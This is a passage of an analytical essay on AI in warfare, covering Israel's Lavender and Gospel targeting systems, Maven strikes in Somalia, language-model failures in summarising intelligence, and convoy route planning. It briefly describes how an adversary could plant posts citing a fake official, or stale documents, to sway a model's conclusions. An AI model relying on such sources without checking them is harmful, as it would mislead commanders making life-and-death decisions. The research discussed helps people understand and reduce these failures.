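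Language models can also misinterpret military terms. Crifasi notes that to "destroy" a target in military usage means to leave it unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission, not just to damage it physically. General-purpose models don't inherently use this definition, and he thinks they would need structured training on military terms and weapons data. Without that training, a model may produce a fluent plan for the wrong effect.

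The nomination that reaches a commander may omit much of the uncertainty in the evidence. An image from this morning and a building record from ten years ago can look equally current on a map. The commander can't tell from a single symbol whether it is based on three separate sources or one source copied three times. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars. Such a label helps, but the commander would also need to know the date of each piece of evidence and the threshold the nomination passed.

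### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed public allegations about how an army set such a threshold come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used Gospel to propose buildings as targets and Lavender to identify people with suspected links to armed groups. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

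At one stage Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets. One officer told Abraham that the total kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, the list began to include police and civil defence workers. The officers also said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had links to Hamas.

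If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. But a sample only measures accuracy at the threshold in use at the time. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the share of mistakes should rise, and an army that still cited 90% would be relying on an outdated test.

One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report.

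The argument resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The documentary includes interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The directors conclude that the army killed civilians intentionally, and add that in many cases the intended target wasn't in the house that the army bombed. The target's absence is a separate source of error from Lavender's score. If there is a 90% chance that a man is a militant and a 60% chance that he is at home, a strike on the house has only a 54% chance of hitting a militant target.

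*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces the military's seven-point reply. The military said that AI had never independently selected targets, that only authorised intelligence officers identified them, and that operational commanders decided whether to strike. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts, not a list of approved targets. It also argued that the film's interviewees had usually seen only the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest.

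Much of this is compatible with the 2024 testimony. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds can still be authorised to do so, and none of the seven points gives a typical review time. The argument about early stages is stronger, because an intelligence officer may not know what lawyers and air force planners check later. But it doesn't fit every witness, since one officer in the film says he gave the clearance to bomb houses after hearing families inside.

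The two sides contradict each other more directly on civilian deaths. A person in the film claims that the rules allowed 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The military denies that its directives ever authorised strikes automatically based on a fixed number. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that such formulas existed in some form but were never meant to lead to automatic approval. Such numbers can influence decisions even when approval isn't automatic, if officers come to treat them as normal.

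Other reporting focuses more on what commanders accepted than on the software. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), Manson discusses the gap between American and Israeli standards for civilian harm. The US officials she spoke to saw no violation of the laws of war in Israel's approach, but described it as "leaning in towards autonomous processes". A Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald quotes Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, who thought Israel had changed its standard for acceptable civilian casualties during the war. On this account, the decisive factors were how confident commanders had to be about a target and how many civilian deaths they would accept, so the same software with stricter limits would have led to fewer strikes.

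In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis of Lavender and place more of the blame on the system itself. The disagreement matters for other armies because a force could adopt similar software and use it more carefully if the limits were the main problem. But if the problem is scoring a whole population from indirect signs of membership, a higher threshold would reduce mistakes without removing their cause.

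The public record is clearer about volume. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a cabinet exchange about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. By day 35, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, at least 2.9 times the 2014 rate. These figures don't show how many targets came from AI, but the shortage of approved targets had clearly ended.

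### Somalia after Maven arrived

The US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The numbers below come from Bot Mutiny's account of the analysis, except for the last row, which is calculated from the others.

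| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

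The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference in shares at least this large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and its *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the main collector changed halfway through the "after" period. The page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that the US confirmed or that Airwars graded as fairly reported. Shabibi's two minimums total 104 in just four years, so his analysis probably used a broader definition or later data.

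Other counts differ even more. In 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). According to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025), the think tank New America estimated that 219 strikes in President Trump's first term killed 6 to 31 civilians. New America's highest estimate for those four years is less than half of Shabibi's minimum for two of them.

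Even perfect counts wouldn't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

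A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. But the Pentagon keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes classified, and its own records may not reliably show which strikes used it. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped find them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in a strike that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes.

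The headline of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but encourages readers to infer that AI caused the rise. Shabibi's narrower and sounder conclusion is that the Somalia data contain no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate.

### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of these systems expect them to help protect civilians and reduce errors. A Palantir spokesperson, replying to questions about Somalia, called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Crifasi thinks better timing and better matching of weapons to targets could eliminate errors that people introduce during vetting.

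A model can watch every part of a video continuously, which a tired analyst can't. The vehicle at Barisha shows that software can detect something people have missed. Software could also warn a crew that a family car has just entered the blast area. Such a warning can be useful even after a missile has been fired. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Israeli air force sometimes redirected missiles in flight because civilians had unexpectedly appeared, though it doesn't credit AI with spotting them. At Kunduz, headquarters had the coordinates and the list, and software could have compared them in seconds.

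It makes sense for commanders to set a low threshold for warnings about civilians and a high one for target nominations, even if the same model produces both. A false alarm in a search for launchers may lead to a strike on a home, while a false warning that people are near a target usually causes a delay of a few minutes or a missed opportunity.

This is evidence that AI could save civilians, but it doesn't show that AI has done so in a war. To show that, a force would have to record its software's warnings and how crews responded. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could refine targeting but finds that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

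Ben Daniel, who regards the Israeli campaign as genocide, argues that as Israel's bombs became more precise, its forces used them more freely and killed more people who weren't the intended targets. His objection applies even if the software works as promised. If AI halves civilian deaths per strike but the force triples its strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. A commander might reply that the extra strikes could shorten the war, or that without AI the force would have used less accurate weapons on the same targets. Either could be true in a particular campaign, but a lower death rate per strike wouldn't prove it.

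## How AI selects and summarises intelligence, and what it leaves out

A commander forms a picture of the enemy long before anyone nominates a target, and almost all of it comes second-hand. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as a delegation: decision-makers hand over their senses, and much of their sense-making, to people who can observe what they can't. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

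Language models now do some of that delegated work. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that nobody at the agency helped write it. Ellis promises in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft their key judgements. Drafting is hard to separate from thinking, however, because whoever drafts a judgement also chooses which evidence to mention.

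### From a pile of reports to an answer

Suppose a commander asks whether an enemy brigade has left its barracks. Headquarters has 2,000 possibly relevant reports from the past week, including intercepted calls, informants' accounts, notes on drone video and social media posts.

Software first translates the foreign-language items. A mistake here can cause every later step to miss an item. If the software translates a soldier's slang for fuel as "water" in a call, a search for fuel deliveries won't find that call.

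In the next step, retrieval, many systems convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and then pick the texts closest to the question. A search for a brigade can therefore find a report of "armour on the road" that never mentions one. But the system can also pick texts that resemble the question without helping to answer it, and miss a two-line note that the guard post was empty at dawn, which might settle the matter but doesn't resemble the question.

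The software then ranks the reports it has found, drops apparent duplicates and passes perhaps the top 20 to a language model, which writes a paragraph from them. The order of the reports can affect the result as well as their content. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models' answers changed with the order and repetition of documents, though larger models' answers changed less. If the commander then asks for any evidence against the conclusion and the system doesn't run a new search, the answer will cover only the same 20 reports.

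Some systems offer information before anyone asks for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of software that highlights unusual enemy behaviour for a combatant commander and assesses the risk. The software's settings also determine what counts as unusual.

### Coverage and omission

At three minutes each, reading all 2,000 reports would take 100 hours, or more than twelve analyst shifts, to answer one question. A staff that has time to read only a tenth of them will miss most of the important ones unless it chooses very well. Software that searches all the reports is a big improvement, even if it misses a third of the important ones.

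Debora Pfaff (2026), in the CIA journal note *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, says AI is suited to tasks such as filtering large datasets and translating foreign-language reporting. RUSI sees similar promise in using AI to sift intercepted communications across several languages, but warns that scattered and sparse data in classified systems make this difficult. Software can also check for contradictions on a scale no staff would attempt. The 2,000 reports form almost two million pairs, and a model could flag two reports that place the same brigade in different towns on the same night.

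The fair comparison for AI is with an overworked staff, which also leaves things out. But analysts who have read 200 of 2,000 reports know that 1,800 remain unread, while a commander whose software has processed all 2,000 has no similar reminder that something may have been left out. Software also tends to miss the same kinds of report each time, such as those in a dialect it translates badly, whereas several analysts will make different mistakes from one another.

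An omission is harder to notice than a false statement. An officer who knows the area may object to a false sentence or look up its source, but when the software drops a report, the summary can be accurate in every word and still mislead. Finding the gap means going through the discarded material, which is the work the software was meant to save. If 2 of the 1,980 discarded reports would have changed the assessment, a reviewer who spends five hours reading 100 of them at random has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. People also lose track of evidence without AI, and an analyst's note about the site in Minab went unseen before the strike there.

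Few public tests of language models use real intelligence reporting. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot about intelligence analysis and found that it explained the subject well, but the study was qualitative and reported no error rates. Disaster response is a closer parallel, because relief agencies write situation reports much as military staffs do.

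Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, used two DeepSeek V4 models to write situation reports from English-language tweets about five disasters, then compared 261 of these with 121 reports by professional humanitarian organisations. Other language models scored how well each report covered 15 topics, such as casualties, displaced people and blocked roads. For Cyclone Idai, one judge model scored the best group of machine reports at 0.827 and the human reports at 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three other judge models scored the human reports higher.

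By that measure the machine reports looked nearly as complete as the professional ones, but in the three main disasters they contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in the same day's official reports. Most of those figures had never appeared in the tweets, so a better model couldn't have recovered them. An officer who checked such a report by its headings would find sections on casualties, displacement and access, but no sign that most of the official figures were missing.

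### Lost caveats

People rarely use formal probabilities when they pass on information. In an intercepted message, a driver might say, "I think we're leaving tonight, maybe", and a summary could easily shorten this to "the unit leaves tonight".

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) measured this kind of loss in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Compression tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal expressions of uncertainty sometimes became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. The study covered one language and one subject, so the size of the effect may not carry over to intercepted calls, but drivers and informants use the same type of hedge.

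Asking a model to summarise more carefully may not make its summary more accurate. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models tended to turn limited scientific findings into broader claims, and that asking for a faithful summary made this worse. Claude models were an exception, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. One possible cause of the bias is that people give lower ratings to hedged answers, and developers use such ratings in training. Because models differ, a headquarters should test the one it uses.

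Even when a summary keeps a hedge, the meaning may change. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models' readings of probability words with results from 20 studies of people. Most models were consistent when they converted words to numbers and back again, but a few did no better than chance.

Summaries can also go wrong by joining two hedged statements. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the brigade has enough fuel to move and, if it does, a 70% chance that it will leave tonight. Each step is likely, but the chance that it leaves tonight is only 49%. Describing the departure as "likely" would therefore overstate the odds, even though the summary kept the original hedge.

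### Invented and misattributed content

Language models sometimes state things that appear in none of their sources. In the three main disasters Kumar studied, 85% to 90% of the figures in the machine reports matched a number in that day's tweets, and a manual check of 25 such matches found 24 to be genuine. The remaining 10% to 15% is a rough upper limit on the share of invented figures, because the model may have calculated some of them as totals or conversions. Invented figures are fairly easy to catch because a reviewer can search the sources for them.

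Misattribution takes longer to find because the cited report exists and concerns the right subject, even though it doesn't support the claim. A summary might say that the brigade is loading ammunition and cite a report that someone saw lorries near the barracks. A reader in a hurry may take the citation as proof that someone has checked the claim. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark called FORCEBENCH that tests for relevant citations that are too weak or too narrow for the claims attached to them.

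A source's label can also influence a model more than it should. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models weighted evidence differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing in the text confirmed that origin. An enemy could exploit this by planting posts that quote a supposed ministry official.

A model's confidence ratings offer limited protection against mistranslation. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) asked four models to translate specialist terms and rate their confidence. The ratings stayed high even when the models had missed the main equivalent, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's were lower than the others' in those cases. Military speech is full of specialist terms, and a commander who doesn't know the language can't spot a fluent mistranslation.

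### Several reports that repeat one source

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one source's claim reaches them by several routes and looks like confirmation. For example, an informant says a brigade has left. An allied service passes on the same informant's account, and a local news site publishes it after a leak, so headquarters has three reports that all come from one informant.

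Suppose the commander starts with even odds that the brigade has left, and that each report favours the claim 3 to 1. This means a report saying "it has left" is three times as likely to appear if the brigade really has left. For independent reports, the odds multiply:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or a probability of 27/28 = 96%

If all three repeat one informant, the odds rise only once:

1 × 3 = 3 to 1, or a probability of 3/4 = 75%

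If three reports agree on a claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand, and each source is right 75% of the time, the claim is 96% likely to be true if the reports are independent. If all three come from one source, it is only 75% likely, and the chance of being wrong is seven times as high (1 in 4 instead of 1 in 28). Often nobody knows whether the reports are independent. If there is a 50% chance that all three come from one source, the probability is 82%. When the claim is true, three agreeing reports turn up 42% of the time if they are independent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and 75% of the time if they are copies, which averages 58.6%. When it is false, the figures are 1.6% and 25%, which average 13.3%. The odds that the claim is true are therefore about 4.4 to 1, or 82%. This is closer to 75% than to 96% because copies always agree, so agreement is itself a reason to suspect copying.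 Even a 10% suspicion lowers the probability from 96% to 92%.

Copying is common in open sources. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave four AI models false claims about invented people, supported by made-up news reports, and recorded how often each model marked the claims as true. The table shows the results for 80 such claims.

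| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models accepted claims almost as often when a report had been copied as when it had been confirmed, and the warning made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when a note described the copies as one source, although it gave no verdict on about a tenth of them. It still accepted 36% when the three reports were worded differently and the note described them as rewrites of one story.

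Rewording also defeats software that removes duplicates. The detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. This is a particular problem for armed forces that summarise with AI, because every summary is a rewrite. If two headquarters each summarise the same informant's report and a third collects both summaries, its software will probably count them as separate evidence.

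These are older or smaller models, and newer ones do better at parts of the task. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was asked to identify which of two medical papers came from a new trial and which reported more results from a trial already in evidence. It was right in all ten attempts on each of three medical topics. But when weighing the evidence in a separate task, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts on each topic. On two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. The study tested few topics, but the model clearly identified a link in one task and failed to apply it in another.

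Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) found in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that instructing a model to count each source once can make its estimates worse. They wrote 2,976 artificial problems, each with two sources that issued three reports apiece, and calculated the correct probability for every one. Counting a source once is right if its three reports are copies, but three patrols from one battalion may each have looked for themselves, in which case the second and third reports add evidence. In problems of this second kind, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule in every case and were typically about 21 percentage points off.

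The strongest models can therefore do this arithmetic when they have information about how the reports are related, which Shao and colleagues supplied in the prompt. A headquarters often doesn't have it. Agencies conceal their informants' identities for good reasons, so it may not be clear that two reports came from the same person.

### Old records that look current

Retrieval software can easily return an outdated record, because the old and new versions cover the same subject. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit, so a similarity search can't identify which is in force.

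In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how outdated documents affect a model's answers. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had reversed, and tested each model on questions it had answered correctly unaided. One outdated document made Llama models change 30% of their correct answers and Qwen models 37%. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers this way.

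Adding dates helped little. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and moved only the question's stated date from before the reversal to after it, and the models' answers changed only modestly. But if the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47.

That remedy works for medical guidelines, which have official end dates. No one announces that an enemy unit has moved out of a building, so a staff has to estimate how quickly a record loses its value. If a fixed share of similar sites changes in each period and none changes back, then

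confidence now = confidence when recorded × (1 − chance of change per period)^(number of periods)

The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Record | Confidence when recorded | Chance of change | Age | Confidence now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway at an airfield | 95% | 1% a year | 10 years | 86% |
| Building occupied by a military unit | 95% | 10% a year | 10 years | 33% |
| Mobile launcher in a field | 95% | 20% an hour | 6 hours | 25% |

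A ten-year-old runway record can still be fairly good, while a six-hour-old launcher report can be nearly useless. A rule such as "distrust anything over a year old" would get both wrong. The commander needs to know how old the information is and how fast that kind of fact changes.

A fused display can hide how old its information is. RUSI describes Maven as a "single pane of glass" for data from many sources. As with target nominations, one symbol can combine facts of very different ages. If the display gives one "last updated" time, it may well be that of the newest fact. Correcting the spelling of a place name can make the whole entry look recent, as can moving it to a new database that stamps every record with the import date. Even a new satellite image may show only that a building is standing, not who is inside. Dating each fact instead of each symbol would at least show which facts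 are old.

### The standards that human analysts must meet

American intelligence agencies have rules against several of these failures. According to a National Intelligence University paper, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used terms for confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require in 2004 that evaluators check whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued standards in 2007, and its director last approved them in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

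ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including the "age and continued currency of information". Analysts must separate their own assumptions and judgements from what sources reported, consider other explanations and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. They must also say when a judgement has changed. A companion directive requires them to cite a source whenever a judgement depends on it, not only when they quote it, as pangearesearch explains in *Show Your Work*.

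In intelligence assessments, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence, and may not put the two in the same sentence. For example, an analyst could judge that a brigade has likely left, then add that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one informant. Software that reports a single score of 0.7 merges likelihood and confidence, so the commander can't tell whether collecting more intelligence would help.

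AI can meet the formal requirements of many of these rules. It can use only the approved probability words and attach a citation to every sentence. Ellis also wants AI to check drafts against the standards, which seems sensible because software can catch a missing date or a forbidden phrase more reliably than a tired editor.

Meeting them in substance is harder. A summary with three citations satisfies the citation rule even if all three reports repeat one informant's claims. It also can't include contrary evidence that the retrieval step discarded. The machine reports in Kumar's study were less likely than the professional ones to state their date, issuer and authority, partly because tweets don't supply those details. The professional reports were incomplete too, averaging between 0.71 and 0.85 out of 1 for completeness in the three main disasters.

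The standards also assume a finished product that somebody can review, but a chatbot's answer to one commander may reach its only reader within seconds. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes intelligence in such a setting as "the environment in which they decide" rather than a delivered product. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, warns that platforms which reward speed and easy reading gradually make restraint harder, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Pfaff would require analysts to mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used, but this record would help a later investigator more than a commander with two minutes to decide.

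The directive allows analysts to adapt the standards to the time available, so a short answer can comply. For the brigade, it might read: "The brigade has likely left its barracks. Confidence is low because all three reports trace back to one informant, who last had access 30 hours ago. A satellite image taken since then shows vehicles still parked inside." A language model can easily write those sentences if someone has recorded where the three reports came from and the search has not left out the image.

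## How software plans supply routes, and how the plans fail

If an enemy brigade may be moving, the guns facing it will need ammunition, and someone has to decide which lorries carry it and by which road. Software can produce a delivery plan in minutes, but the plan depends on the staff's figures for how many shells each battery has left and how dangerous each road is. The enemy has good reason to change both before the convoy sets out.

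### The routing problem

Mathematicians call this the vehicle routing problem. George Dantzig and John Ramser were the first to address it, according to *Robust Vehicle Routing Problem in the Presence of a Proactive Attacker* (2023). A planner has a set of loads, a fleet of vehicles and a road network, and must choose which vehicle takes which load along which route. In the military version, the aim is to make this total as small as possible:

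total cost = sum over all trips of (a × hours + b × litres of fuel + p × L)

Here a is the cost of an hour on the road, b is the cost of a litre of fuel, p is the chance of losing the convoy on that trip, and L is the harm if that happens. The plan must also keep each vehicle within its capacity, deliver every load before its deadline, and keep heavy lorries off weak bridges.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of stops. One lorry can visit 10 batteries in about 3.6 million orders, and 15 batteries in about 1.3 trillion. Software therefore searches for a good plan without trying every one.

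Parcel companies solve this problem every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that firms such as UPS and Amazon can do so because they keep a current record of every parcel, vehicle, warehouse and worker. The same mathematics applies to ammunition, but military deliveries may have to travel off-road or under fire. Civilian planners also face uncertainty, mostly about travel times, demand and which customers will need a delivery. Military planners must also allow for an enemy who can move an ambush when a convoy changes route.

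### Choosing between two roads

Suppose a convoy can reach the guns by either of two roads. In arbitrary units, losing the convoy would cost 500 and each hour on the road costs 10, including fuel.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of losing the convoy | 4% | 1% |
| Cost of time | 20 | 30 |
| Expected loss | 20 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **35** |

The software recommends B, but B is better only while its true risk is below 2%, because at 2% its total equals A's: 30 + (500 × 0.02) = 40. If the 1% comes from a three-day-old report and an enemy drone team has since moved within range, A may now be the better road. The software will still give B a total of 35, which doesn't show the report's age. It would help a commander more by reporting that B is better unless its risk has passed 2%, and that someone last checked the road three days ago.

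Real risks can change by much more than this. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a Ukrainian commander says supply robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four. If missions within each period are equally dangerous, the chance of losing a robot on a mission has risen from about 7–8% to 25–33%. A planner still using the old rate would underestimate the danger by a factor of about four.

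The choice also depends on L, the weight given to losing the convoy. If L were below about 333, A would be the better road even with accurate threat reports. Someone therefore has to decide how much the crew's lives count before the software can recommend a road. If the guns will run out of shells in two and a half hours, B would arrive too late, so its better score is irrelevant.

### When the enemy learns the route

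Software that always picks the road it scores best will send every convoy the same way until its data change. An enemy who watches for a few days can then ambush convoys on that road.

Suppose the enemy has one ambush team, which can wait on road A or road B and destroys one in five of the convoys it meets. Meeting it adds an average penalty of 100 to a trip. If every convoy takes A, the team waits there and each trip's penalty is 20 + 100 = 120. If every convoy takes B, it is 130. If the staff toss a coin to choose the road before each trip, the team will be on the wrong road half the time wherever it waits. The average penalty then falls to 25 for time and 50 for ambushes, or 75 in total, even though convoys take B, the slower road, half the time.

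Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, applied this idea to real road maps in work with the US Office of Naval Research. Their software starts with a few possible routes and a few possible attack plans. It finds the best route against those attacks and the best attack against those routes, adds both to the lists, and repeats until neither side can gain much by changing. It then gives a set of routes with a probability for each. For a map of eastern Ukraine with more than 18,000 road segments, the process took less than three seconds.

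The table gives the chance of getting through against the strongest attacker they simulated.

| Journey | Fastest route | Best single route that allows for attacks | Randomised routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 2% | No better | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 8% | 20% | 71% |

The figures for single routes are based on the assumption that the enemy knows the route and places its attacks accordingly, which is reasonable for the twentieth convoy on a road but not for the first. The survival rates also depend on the assumption that an attack on a bridge stops half the vehicles and an attack elsewhere stops a fifth. The second journey shows that randomising the route helps less where the roads pass through a few bottlenecks.

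A staff that underestimates the enemy's drone teams can lose much of the benefit of randomising routes. In the Ukrainian simulation, only 42% of convoys got past the strongest attacker on routes designed for the weakest, compared with 71% on routes designed for the strongest.

Software that randomises routes will sometimes send a convoy down a road that looks worse than the alternative. If the enemy destroys that convoy, the commander will find it hard to explain the choice to the crew's families. But a commander who always overrules the software and picks the better-looking road makes the convoys predictable again.

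### Ammunition supply in four steps

Choosing a road is the last part of a longer process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the supply of ammunition to US Army artillery into four steps and propose extending Maven to help with all of them. They start from the worry that guns will run out of shells sooner if software helps them fire at more targets.

The staff begin by forecasting what ammunition the guns will fire, using the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy's situation. Maven already holds the target list, so software could use it to estimate how many shells the guns will need.

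Next, each unit reports what it has, what it has used and what it will need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These stock reports are often wrong. Major Sarah Barron, who trains logistics units at Fort Irwin in California, explains why in *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025). A platoon that runs out of time to count its supplies writes "No change". Other reports never arrive because a unit is moving or its network is down. Units also disagree about what to count, such as whether rations are "consumed" once soldiers have them in their packs. Staffs often add the reports together and pass on the total without checking it.

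Gaps in logistics reporting are not new. In the U.S. Army's *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight*, trainers at Fort Polk, Louisiana, put brigades' logistics status reporting at below 48% over six consecutive exercises.

In Barron's example of a false report, each battalion in a brigade asks for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room to store. The brigade then requests more than 15,000 unnecessary gallons from its division, which sends four large tankers and eight soldiers on a needless trip. The battalions' own supply companies each send an extra fuel lorry with two more soldiers. Routing software alone wouldn't prevent any of this, because it would plan an efficient route for the four tankers whether or not the fuel was needed.

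A phone call from a logistics officer would have prevented the wasted journey, and software could flag the reports that warrant a call. Barron's warning signs include a unit that reports more fuel than it can hold, and one whose stock falls from 100% to 15% without an operation to explain it. Maven sends out fire orders, so it could also compare those orders with reported stocks. If a battery had 400 shells at its last count, has since received orders to fire 240 and still reports "No change", somebody should check with the battery. The Army is developing digital stock reports, which should be quicker and reduce copying errors, but a platoon could still enter "No change" when its stock has changed.

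The third step is the order, which staff now prepare by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that Maven could keep a draft order up to date, ready for a commander to review and send. The rules behind the draft would need care. Barron writes that units have typically reported "red" once their stocks fell to 70%. If red triggers an emergency delivery, crews will take risks to top up a unit that still has most of its fuel. She proposes that units use more of their stocks before resupply and receive larger, less frequent deliveries.

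Finally, planners arrange the distribution. They need to know which lorries and drivers are available and which roads are open, and they must coordinate with the commanders whose areas the convoy will cross. Army engineers are developing tools that could supply a live route map. Much of the other information is in individual units' spreadsheets, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think getting access to it is a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

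### The air tasking cycle as an allocation problem

Planning a day of air strikes involves mathematics similar to that of planning parcel deliveries. Aircraft carry bombs from air bases much as vans carry parcels from warehouses, although each aircraft needs a suitable crew and may have to refuel from a tanker on the way.

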